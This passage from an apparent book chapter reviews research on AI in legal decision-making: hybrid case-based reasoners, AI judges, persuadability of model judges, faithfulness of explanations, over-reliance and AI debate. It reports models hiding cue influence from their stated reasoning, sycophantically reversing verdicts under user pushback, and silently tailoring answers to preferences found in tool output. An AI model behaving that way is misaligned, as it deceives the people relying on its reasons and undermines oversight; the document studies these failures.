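Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025) divide the work in roughly this way in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, using invented credit card applications instead of lawsuits. Suppose a bank refused an applicant with a limited credit history. It approved another who also had a limited credit history, and too little income, but who had held a stable job for a long time. A new applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank.

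The formal method they build on starts from a default result, and a more specific precedent overrides a less specific one with the opposite result. A precedent counts only if the new case has all of its factors. The approval doesn't count, because the new applicant has neither the low income nor the stable job. The refusal remains, so the bank should refuse the new applicant.

Normally, somebody would first have to code the factors in both old cases. In the new system, only the new case needs factors. A language model reads the plain description of each old case and decides whether the new applicant's factors cover it. If they do, the model lists which of those factors the old case contains. The formal method then works out the result.

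Fungwacharakorn and colleagues compared this system with putting all the cases into a single prompt. The system did better only when the new case had many factors. When there are few factors, the formal method may have little to add, and the model can still misread a case.

The system's result is easier to check than an answer from a single prompt because a reader can see which old case decided the matter and which factors the model found in it. But factor ascription is still a problem. If the model wrongly rules out a precedent, the argument built from the remaining cases will still look good. Real judgments are also much longer and messier than a few sentences about a loan applicant. *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation* (Ashley, 2026) describes projects in which Ashley's students tried similar hybrids on legal cases, as well as prompts that spell out the form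 of the argument.

### Does the conclusion follow from the law?

When a clear rule governs the case, language models can be very good at applying it. In the war crimes appeal from *Judge AI*, GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, unlike the 31 federal judges. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago, who ran the test, tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a human judge, but none worked.

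In an April 2026 lecture, summarised in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described another experiment. It concerned choice of law, the question of which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. The AI models applied the governing rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes.

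Posner thinks such rigid rule-following, which law students share, may be a weakness, so he doesn't conclude that AI should replace judges. In a close case, he wants a human to decide.

His objection is stronger when the law requires judgment, for example about what is reasonable, because rigidity is then a fault. If a rule settles the matter, litigants are entitled to have it applied rigidly, and one who loses because the judge found the other side more likeable has a legitimate complaint.

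Writing a judgment also takes more than applying a rule. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model, on the exam that selects members of Poland's appeal chamber for public procurement. The models could search a collection of Polish procurement law. They did satisfactorily on the 50 multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part, in which candidates have two hours to analyse a case and write a judgment. The problems included wrong citations of legal provisions and weak logical argument.

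The team also used language models to grade the judgments, and those grades often differed from the official committee's. Models of that generation therefore couldn't reliably check each other's legal reasoning either.

### Persuasive words and the work behind them

Some lawyers and judges already use language models to interpret legal texts. One American appeal concerned whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom asked AI models what the word ordinarily means and described their answers in a separate opinion. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky has given the model Claude entire case files and asked it to write the judgment.

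In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that such experiments prove much less than their supporters think. One of their objections is that the models' answers are unreliable. They re-examined published examples and found that small changes to the model, its settings or the wording of the question could change the answer, often enough to alter the outcome of a case. They compare asking a model once to running a consumer survey with one respondent and improvised questions.

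Their other objection is that even if a model's answers were perfectly stable, someone would still have to show that they match how the relevant community uses a word. A careful survey of people who eat breakfast cereal could give a stable figure for the temperature of the sun, but it would only measure what those people believe.

Grimmelmann and colleagues extend this argument to entire judgments. People accept a judge's opinion as legitimate because they assume the judge worked from the legal sources towards a conclusion. Persuasive writing used to be some evidence that the judge had done this. A language model can write persuasively without doing so, and Grimmelmann and colleagues therefore think readers should now trust fluent legal prose less.

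The choice-of-law results don't contradict them. Choice-of-law rules can give a right answer that a researcher knows in advance, but the meaning of "landscaping" is disputed because no rule settles it. Stable answers in the first kind of case are weak evidence about the second.

A supporter of AI judging could fairly reply that the process doesn't matter if the reasons are sound, provided someone checks them. Canadian courts don't require judges to explain how they arrived at a decision either. But checking the citations in a long judgment takes hours, and the argument fails if readers accept the reasons because they sound like law.

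### A judge who can be persuaded, but not too easily

Many appeals depend on questions where both sides have sound arguments, so checking each argument separately won't settle who should win. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied what persuades a model in such cases.

They explain why a judge has to be open to persuasion. Both parties have a right to a hearing, and a hearing is pointless if the judge has already decided. Judges are also more likely to get the answer right after hearing both sides. But the decision has to be the judge's own. If the more skilful advocate always wins, the result depends on who could afford the better lawyer. A good argument should persuade a judge because it raises a point that matters under the law, not because it is well phrased.

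The hard questions came from 15 appeals in which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates, each writing arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judges. Each received the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, and the two arguments always came from different advocates.

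Because the advocates took sides at random, each should have won about half the time if the judge ignored the quality of the arguments. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability as the distance between an advocate's win rate and one half. If one advocate beats another in 75 of 100 trials, the judge's persuadability for that pair is 0.25.

All 20 judges were persuadable to some degree. For each judge, the more successful advocate in a pair won between 58 and 70 per cent of the time, averaged over all pairs. The gap was usually widest between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o. The table gives results for six judges. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the judge first decided without arguments and then saw only an argument for the other side.

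| Judge | Strongest advocate beat the weakest | Verdict changed when the order of the parties was reversed | Verdict changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Magistral Small | 72% | 38% | 86% |
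| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

The other columns suggest that GPT-5 nano couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones, even though it looks like the most independent judge in the first column. Its verdict changed more often than a coin toss would when the parties swapped places. The larger closed models resisted one-sided arguments, so their lower persuadability probably reflects their own assessment of the case.

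The order of the arguments has no legal significance, so a verdict that depends on it is defective. For the best models, some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency between runs, which gives a losing litigant just as much reason to complain. With no arguments at all, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its more common answer 92 per cent of the time. At that rate, two runs would disagree in up to about 15 per cent of cases (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), which is more than the 11 per cent in the table. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives about 6 per cent, far below its 18 per cent in the table, so order probably did affect its verdicts.

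Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed its decision 55 per cent of the time, instead of 11 per cent, when the prompt included its earlier decision followed by a user's argument for the other side. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. They think that presenting arguments from two opposing sides largely removes the problem, because there is no single user to agree with.

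They also tested whether the judges responded to legal content or to style. They had an advocate argue against a copy of itself, and gave only one of the two a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The one with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, which would happen by chance once in 256 times. Legal content therefore makes some difference, though the effect was small in most match-ups.

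The model judges' ratings also seem to depend on style, or on something else that lawyers don't value. Two law graduates compared pairs of arguments and picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the model judges consistently did. The graduates are a weak standard, since they agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs.

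Suttle and Lillis did not run the test on human judges, so we don't know whether these models are easier to sway than the people they might assist. Suttle and Lillis see how much influence an advocate's skill should have as a political question, especially over people less able to argue their own case.

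## Do a model's stated reasons show what produced its decision?

A language model's written reasons may pass every check and still have played no part in producing its verdict. That may not matter to a losing party who only wants an argument to attack on appeal, but it should concern anyone deciding whether to use the model on the next case, because whatever produced this verdict will probably affect that one too.

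Sound reasons justify the verdict under the law, while a faithful explanation reports what actually produced it. To see how the two can come apart, suppose a court has already held that a plaintiff loses if engineers can work out the secret from the product. A program then decides the latch dispute for the manufacturer:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The program relied on the fact that engineers can work out the latch from the product, and gives that reason. | The program relied on the manufacturer being the larger company, but gives the reason about engineers. |
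| Unsound | The program relied on the manufacturer being the larger company, and gives that reason. | The program relied on the manufacturer being the larger company, but writes that it never agreed to keep the design secret, which is false. |

A lawyer who checks the sound but unfaithful explanation will find nothing wrong with it. The fault becomes apparent only when a small company copies a large one's product and the program rules against the small company on the same facts.

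Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, from its plausibility, or how convincing people find it. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation. Plausibility also doesn't guarantee soundness, since a convincing explanation can get the law wrong.

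### Highlighting, extracting and writing

A program can make its prediction first and look for the important words afterwards. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) describes the usual procedure, which is to give every word an importance score, as LIME does, and keep the words that score highest. Because the verdict already exists, the highlighted words are only a hypothesis about what produced it. Researchers test that hypothesis with two measures:

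sufficiency = 1 − (confidence on the full text − confidence on the highlighted words alone)

comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the highlighted words

Negative differences count as zero. Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident of a human rights violation on the full text, 85 per cent confident on the highlighted words alone, and 40 per cent confident without them. Sufficiency is then 0.95 and comprehensiveness is 0.50.

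Namazov and colleagues used rescaled versions of these measures to test two methods for highlighting passages in Strasbourg cases. MaRC did better on both measures, scoring 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, against 0.25 and 0.45 for random highlighting. ISR scored 0.28 and 0.62, so its sufficiency was barely above random. But ISR did better than MaRC on a further test, which deletes the highlighted words and retrains the model. Which explanation ranks as more faithful can therefore depend on the test.

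In seven of ten cases, a legal expert judged that MaRC's passages neither supported a violation nor sufficed to establish one. The expert judged the same of ISR's passages in nine of ten. Many of the passages were fragments, such as "the neighbours . 11 . on 5" from a Russian dispute over a flat. ISR's fragments in that case contain nearly every number from 6 to 19 in order, and these look like paragraph numbers. An earlier Strasbourg model had relied on paragraph numbers, so the fragments may be useless as legal reasons but still a fairly accurate report of what this model used.

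Another design guarantees that the explanation affects the output. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) describes a selector model that extracts passages from the text and a predictor model that receives only those passages, so the predictor must base its answer on them. But the selector processes the whole text, and the design doesn't guarantee that we can tell why it chose those passages. *This Reads Like That* (2023) summarises an objection that Jacovi and Goldberg raised in later work. If the two models are trained together, the selector may in effect decide the case and choose passages that signal its decision. For example, it could extract a date whenever it detects a violation, and the predictor could learn that dates mean "violation". Jacovi and Goldberg call such passages "Trojan explanations".

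A program that predicts from factors gives a stronger guarantee if readable rules connect the factors to the verdict. In the hybrid that puts an expert-written framework on top of BERT, anyone can recompute the verdict from the factors, but this doesn't show how BERT identified them. *LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) still lists accurate identification of legal factors as one of two main obstacles for such methods.

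Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The model generates each word from all the text before it, including its own reasoning. The reasoning can therefore affect the answer, but it is not guaranteed to. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) points out that written steps may influence the answer and still omit crucial parts of the decision process.

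Training can also teach a model to start from a verdict and work back to a justification. In *JPO*, a small model learned criminal law from rationales written by a "teacher" model that had seen the court's judgment. In early experiments, the teacher reasoned backwards from that judgment. When the researchers' prompt made it reason forwards from the facts, the small model's verdicts responded much more reliably to changes in decisive facts.

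If the program writes its reasons after the verdict, the written reasons can't have affected that verdict. They may still accurately describe what produced it, just as a judge can recall why she decided a case, but showing that they do requires separate evidence.

### Why expert ratings don't measure faithfulness

*Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) presents a program that predicts the result of an appeal before writing an explanation. It splits an Indian appeal document into the decisions it records and has a language model summarise the present court's ruling. The model then compares the ruling with what the appellant wanted and outputs "granted" or "dismissed". Finally, the program gives the model this predicted result and instructs it to write an explanation that justifies it, under headings such as facts, legal issues and reasoning. If the prediction is wrong, the model writes a justification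 for the wrong result.

Three practising advocates rated 25 explanations from each of four language models on a scale of one to five. GPT-4o mini did best, with 4.57 for clarity, 4.37 for usefulness and 4.96 for "linking", which measures how well the explanation connects the facts and law to the predicted outcome.

The advocates saw the case document, the prediction and the explanation. The rating guidelines define usefulness partly as help in understanding "the reasoning behind the AI's decision", but the explanation was the only information the advocates had about that reasoning. If a second program had reached the same prediction by counting paragraph numbers and printed the same explanation, they would have had no grounds for giving it a lower score. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that people can't tell from reading an explanation whether it is faithful, because if they understood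 the model they wouldn't need the explanation.

The ratings don't fully measure soundness either, because the guidelines don't require the advocates to check that each cited law exists or that each fact is correct. A score of 4.96 for linking is good evidence that the text reads as a coherent justification, which is useful in a draft that a lawyer will check.

Measuring whether explanations help people do better at a task doesn't show whether those explanations reflect what produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although the highlighted words played no part in producing the program's answer.

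### Adding a cue and reading the reasoning

Researchers can test faithfulness by adding a known influence to the prompt. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ask a model a multiple-choice question and then repeat it with a cue, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B". They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the cued answer. Another language model then reads the written reasoning and decides whether it says that the cue led to the answer, which requires more than repeating the professor's opinion.

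In one example, the question is which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. The model correctly picks the Mississippian culture without the cue, but picks the Hohokam when the cue is added. A faithful response says that Mississippian seems to fit best but that the professor's choice deserves respect, while an unfaithful one just asserts that the Hohokam built temple mounds.

The experiment resembles Spamann and Klöhn's, in which judges' written reasons left out the sympathy that had influenced their decisions. In 2023, language models such as GPT-3.5 also justified their switched answers without mentioning the cue. Reasoning models mentioned the cue more often. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59 per cent of switched answers, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. But when the user replied "I don't think that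 is right. Are you sure?", hardly any model of either kind gave that message as its reason for switching.

One possible cause is that developers often train non-reasoning models by rewarding the whole response, including the reasoning, for pleasing human readers. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of responses, it gave higher scores to those that left out the cue's influence. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o stood in for the reward models that developers use.

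Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger version with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 10,276 switched answers. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as acknowledging the cue in 69.7 per cent of them. Young also used a "pipeline", which searched for phrases that suggested acknowledgement and sent unclear cases to three other language models. The last two columns come from a rougher keyword search, applied separately to the reasoning and to the final answer shown to the user.

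| Model | Acknowledged the cue, Claude's judgment | Acknowledged the cue, pipeline | Keywords in reasoning | Keywords in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

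Among the 12 models, Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by the pipeline's count but seventh by Claude's judgment. Scores also depend on how the cue is worded. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in an earlier study, whose cues were less explicit than Young's, and 59 and 75 per cent in two other studies. A court buying a model therefore could not treat any of these figures as a fixed property of it.

The gap between the last two columns matters more for law, because a litigant would normally receive only the final answer. GPT-OSS-120B usually mentioned the cue in its reasoning but never in its final answers. Some of the gap may exist because final answers are short, but a reader of those answers would still not learn about the cue.

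The rate also varied with the type of cue. When the prompt claimed that the answer key had come from unauthorised access, the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 79.4 per cent of switched answers. When the prompt claimed that the model had picked the cued answer in an earlier conversation, the figure was 35.5 per cent. An influence that looks improper therefore seems more likely to appear in the reasoning than ordinary pressure to be consistent.

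### Influences that nobody states outright

A model working for a lawyer may encounter influences less obvious than a professor's opinion. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) studies cues about a user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics. Each cue appeared either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned, and was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

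They counted an answer as openly influenced only if the reasoning stated a decision to tailor it to the preference. For all 15 open-weight models, this happened less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when the model had to infer it. The share of all answers that follow the preference without saying so is

share that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that state the decision)

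If half the answers follow the preference and 40 per cent of those disclose it, 30 per cent of all answers follow it without disclosure. This undisclosed share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the preference appeared in material from tools than when it appeared in the user's message. A legal assistant that searches a partner's emails before drafting advice would carry the higher risk, because any preference it found there would come from a tool.

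Some of these answers may have matched the preference by coincidence, since each question had only two sides. In those cases the model had no influence to disclose. Coincidental matches probably make up a larger share of all matches where models follow the cue less often, as they did with material from tools, and this could explain part of the gap.

Instructing models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source, and to state how it shaped the answer, did not reliably help. The instruction narrowed the gap between the two routes for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because preferences in the user's message more often influenced the answer without the model saying so.

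### What a missing cue proves

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes how much these tests can show, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the cue. It also notes that a model may mention a cue while checking its finished answer, even though the cue had no influence on the reasoning. This is a good reason not to equate how often models mention a cue with how often their explanations are faithful. Still, if the professor's opinion changed the answer and the reasoning leaves it out, the reader lacks information they would want.

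Reasons can also be informative without being complete. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave a model's explanations to other models and had them predict its behaviour. The explanations raised the predictions' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. That would help a lawyer who reads a model's reasons in one case and wants to predict its verdict in the next, though most of the errors remained. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for measuring degrees of faithfulness, because they think strictly faithful explanations will probably never be found.

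### Changing the law and keeping the facts

*Cited but Not Consulted* ran a legal version of the test, changing the legal authority instead of adding a cue. It prompted seven open-weight models to name the authority they relied on, reason step by step and then give a verdict. It kept the facts the same but changed which article of the European Convention the question was about.

The paper illustrates this with the example of prison staff who read a detainee's medical letters without consent. That may well violate Article 8, which protects private life, but it is not obviously torture or inhuman treatment under Article 3. A model that applies the article it names should therefore be able to answer yes for Article 8 and no for Article 3.

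The models named the correct authority in 67 to 100 per cent of their answers. In the comparison of Articles 8 and 3, the verdict changed in only 31 to 59 per cent of cases. An unchanged verdict isn't necessarily wrong, because both articles can lead to the same correct answer. Confidentiality contracts provided a cleaner test because the correct answers to the two questions differed in 12 cases. Six models changed their verdict in only 6 to 8 of those cases.

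Twelve cases is a very small sample, and a model may have tried to apply the clause and misread it. The prompt also required the models to name an authority, and they usually did so by repeating the question in their opening sentence. A correct citation in such an answer is therefore weak evidence that the cited law produced the verdict.

In a separate test, replacing the name of a cited American case with "Doe v. Roe" changed at most 22 per cent of answers. This result is less troubling because the surrounding text may have contained all the law the model needed.

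### CATO's factors inside language models

Researchers can also look for legal concepts inside the model. As a language model reads, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) examined whether these numbers reveal which of CATO's 26 factors are present. If they do, researchers might eventually compare the factors in a model's written reasons with the ones that affected its verdict.

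The study used three small open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B. Another language model wrote thousands of passages of two to four sentences, each built around one factor or none. One passage for F19, "no security measures", describes a company that kept its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls. Two other models checked the labels, which also matched human judgment on 217 of the 220 passages checked by hand.

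Zhang and Ashley averaged the language models' activations over each passage and, without changing the models, trained a simple classifier for each factor. Each classifier multiplies the averages by learned weights and adds up the results. Zhang and Ashley then tested the classifiers on passages they had not used for training.

The results are AUC (area under the curve) scores. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen passage that contains the factor than to a randomly chosen passage that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. With the full list of activations, the AUC was at least 0.998 for every factor in all three models.

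A high score from thousands of numbers doesn't show where the information is. To narrow it down, Zhang and Ashley used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express the activations as a combination of many "features", only a few of them active at a time. For each factor, they selected the features that best separated the training passages. These are the average scores on new passages, taken from a middle layer of each model:

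| Model | Five random features | One selected feature | Five selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.551 | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.534 | 0.954 | 0.988 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.578 | 0.950 | 0.986 |

AUC measures how well a classifier ranks passages with a factor above those without it, so an AUC of 0.95 doesn't mean that 95 per cent of the labels are right. For each factor, the test set had about 135 passages that contained it and up to 3,800 that didn't. A classifier with roughly this AUC might find 120 of the 135 and wrongly flag 450 of the others. A lawyer who wanted a list of the factors in a case would find one with that many false alarms hard to use.

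The more serious limit is that a program using only the words and word pairs in each passage, without the activations, also scored nearly 1. The wording alone was enough to identify the factors, so the selected features may respond to typical phrases instead of legally significant facts. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was the best indicator for both F16, that someone could reverse-engineer the product, and F25, that the defendant did. The latch manufacturer relies on F16, and nobody has established F25. A feature that responds to both may only detect mentions of reverse engineering.

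Zhang and Ashley suggest testing passages that change the legal facts but keep similar wording, for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures. They also want to try the method on real judgments, where several factors occur together and the parties dispute the facts.

Even a feature that tracked the legal fact perfectly might play no part in a verdict, just as a judge's file can contain a document that the judge never opens. In this study the models only read passages, so there were no verdicts to explain.

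To test whether a model uses the information, Zhang and Ashley propose suppressing or amplifying a selected feature and seeing whether the output changes. In the latch dispute, a researcher could ask for a verdict, then suppress the feature for F16 while the model reads the same text and ask again. If the manufacturer won before and lost afterwards, and suppressing random features made no difference, the verdict depended on that feature. In Qwen3-1.7B, though, the researcher still couldn't tell whether the model had relied on F16 or F25. If the verdict stayed the same, the written reason about reverse engineering would look doubtful, but other features might have carried the information.

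## Does requiring reasons help people catch wrong decisions?

Suppose a model wrote that it decided the latch dispute because engineers can work out the design from the product, and researchers confirmed that this was its actual reason. If the model had misread the evidence on that point, the latch firm would still need someone to notice the mistake. Written reasons give a reader something to check, but the reader may accept them without checking because they sound convincing.

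In research on AI advice, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) quotes a definition of appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from wrong advice and acting on the difference. An explanation doesn't achieve this if it just makes people slightly more likely to accept any advice, correct or wrong.

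### More agreement without better judgment

An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting AI advice. It measured how often people either followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice.

| What participants saw | Followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 61.8% |
| Overall advice, plus separate advice for each type of input | 63.1% |
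| Overall advice, plus a written explanation | 63.9% |
| All of these | 66.9% |

The scores rise with each addition, but participants overrode correct advice in 20.8 per cent of all trials and wrong advice in only 9.7 per cent. If the four groups were the same size, these figures imply that the advice was right about 75 per cent of the time, so someone who always followed it would have scored higher than every group in the table.

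When advice is usually right, people can improve their score just by agreeing more. Suppose they follow it at the same rate *r* whether it is right or wrong. Their score is then

0.75*r* + 0.25(1 − *r*) = 0.25 + 0.5*r*

Raising *r* by ten percentage points adds five points to the score, roughly the difference between the top and bottom of the table. The experiment's own analysis also found that the groups differed in how often they followed the AI, and that the richer displays did not help people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

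*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) also found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The study included questions from the American law school admission test.

Seeing a model's answers can have this effect even without an explanation. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people worked on 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers made them more accurate on the 46 questions the model had got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on the 76 it had got wrong. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

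A court could copy that arrangement by having a clerk decide from the file whether the latch firm took security measures before seeing the program's conclusion. This would take the clerk longer than reading a finished explanation, but the clerk's answer would be independent of the program's.

The type of material people consult may matter too, because someone who reads only an AI system's explanation has nothing to compare it with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who said they relied more on an AI system used its explanations somewhat more often, while people who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less. These are correlations, so the evidence may have made people sceptical, or people who were already sceptical may have looked for it.

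### Highlighting in legal documents

Few of these experiments use legal work. *Scalable and explainable legal prediction* (Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2021) describes one that does, using disputes over internet domain names. Before developing the two-stage design that predicts a decision from factual features, the researchers used a neural network that gave each part of a case's text a weight when predicting the decision, and highlighted the passages with the largest weights. In a test with 61 people, the highlighting did not demonstrably improve the speed or accuracy of their decisions.

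A test of that size could miss a small benefit. But highlighting might also not help, because it marks a passage without showing which legal condition the passage bears on or which side it favours. A reader who sees "the respondent registered the name in 2009" in yellow still has to work out why the date matters.

*Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2023) examined how people read complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. The researchers gave 206 participants from nine American law schools three complaints, each with a machine-written summary, and asked them questions about each one. They randomly split the participants into two groups that differed only in whether the software also highlighted text in the complaints. Every second, they recorded which lines were on each participant's screen.

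Highlighting did not detectably change how long people spent on each part of a document, though in one of the three complaints it seemed to make them read at a more even pace. Nielsen and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests that lawyers can use such help without giving up their own judgment.

But professional editors had judged all the summaries acceptable, so the participants had no bad summary to catch. Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier study with the same tool, which found that highlighting made legal professionals faster at evaluating summaries and more trusting of them. Those effects are useful if the summary is right, but neither study shows what happens if it is wrong.

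Highlighting can also mislead people about what the software did. Branting warns that explanations produced after a prediction, such as LIME's, may raise due process problems if they misrepresent what the prediction was based on. A claimant could spend a whole appeal attacking a passage that had no effect on the result.

### When checking costs less than starting again

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people decide better only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. For example, solving a hard maze takes a long time, but anyone can follow a route someone else has drawn and check whether it crosses a wall.

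In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced over-reliance on AI when people solved hard mazes, but not easy ones. The researchers think people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. On an easy maze, reading the explanation takes almost as much effort as solving the maze.

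The same calculation applies to a lawyer with a brief written by a program. In this invented example, the brief has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious mistake, which would cost the client £5,000. Redoing the research would take £1,000 of the lawyer's time and reveal nine mistakes in ten. On average it would save

0.10 × 0.90 × £5,000 = £450

which is less than it costs, so she signs the brief unchecked. Now suppose the brief gives the exact paragraph of the judgment that supports each step. Reading those paragraphs costs £50 and reveals half of all mistakes, so it saves £250 on average and is well worth doing.

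But while reasons make checking cheaper, fluent ones can also persuade her not to check. If the brief reads so well that she puts the chance of a mistake at 1 per cent, she will expect a £50 check to save only £25. She will skip it, although the real chance is still 10 per cent.

The mistakes that remain after a quick check of the citations are mostly omissions, because the cited paragraphs can't show which facts the brief left out. To find those facts, the lawyer has to know the file or hear from someone who wants the brief to fail.

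### Two advisers who disagree

Courts deal with missing facts by hearing the other side. HYPO's three-ply arguments have the same structure, with a response meant to raise what the first argument omitted. AI researchers have tested a version of this in which two systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of a language model that had read the story each defended one of the answers. The judge, either a person or a weaker language model, had not read the story but could see which of the debaters' quotations came from it. Without any adviser, people answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly and the weaker models 48 per cent, about the same as guessing. After a debate,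 people answered 88 per cent correctly and the weaker models 76 per cent.

Comparing debate with a single adviser is more informative than comparing it with no adviser, because hearing from an adviser who has read the story should help anyone. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human experts as both debaters and single advisers. The single adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 74 per cent of the time after questioning one adviser and 84 per cent after a debate. Khan and colleagues likewise found that debate worked better than a single AI adviser.

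This comparison favours debate, because the lone adviser is wrong half the time and never admits it. If an honest adviser were right 95 per cent of the time, a judge who simply believed it would do better than the judges in either experiment. Debate is useful when the judge can't tell whether the adviser is honest or competent.

Debate's advantage also depends on whether the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat a single adviser on every task. Compared with no adviser, it helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but results on other tasks, such as mathematics, were mixed. Debate seems to be a good way to get facts out of a document, but it is less clear that it helps judges understand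 reasoning that is too hard for them.

Disputed public questions are a little closer to a lawsuit. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with AI debate than with a single AI adviser. Debate also helped some people who initially doubted the scientific consensus.

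Courtrooms differ from these experiments in important ways. The stories had right answers that the researchers knew, while lawyers can disagree about an appeal even after reading everything. A real judge can read the file instead of depending on quotations. The debaters were also evenly matched, whereas in court a company's legal team may face an employee without a lawyer. The model judges that Suttle and Lillis tested responded to differences between advocates.

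Courts could more easily borrow a software feature from Khan and colleagues' experiment that marked genuine quotations, so the judge could check part of each argument at a glance. A program that did the same for legal citations would help anyone reading a brief, whether or not there is an opponent.

### Three secret scores

People can't check reasons that nobody gives them. Courts in the United States and the Netherlands have ruled quite differently on government scores whose workings were secret.

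The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. It is not an outcome predictor, because it predicts what a person will do rather than how a court will decide. Loomis had pleaded guilty to driving a car without its owner's consent and trying to flee an officer. According to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, the judge who sentenced him to six years cited a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk.

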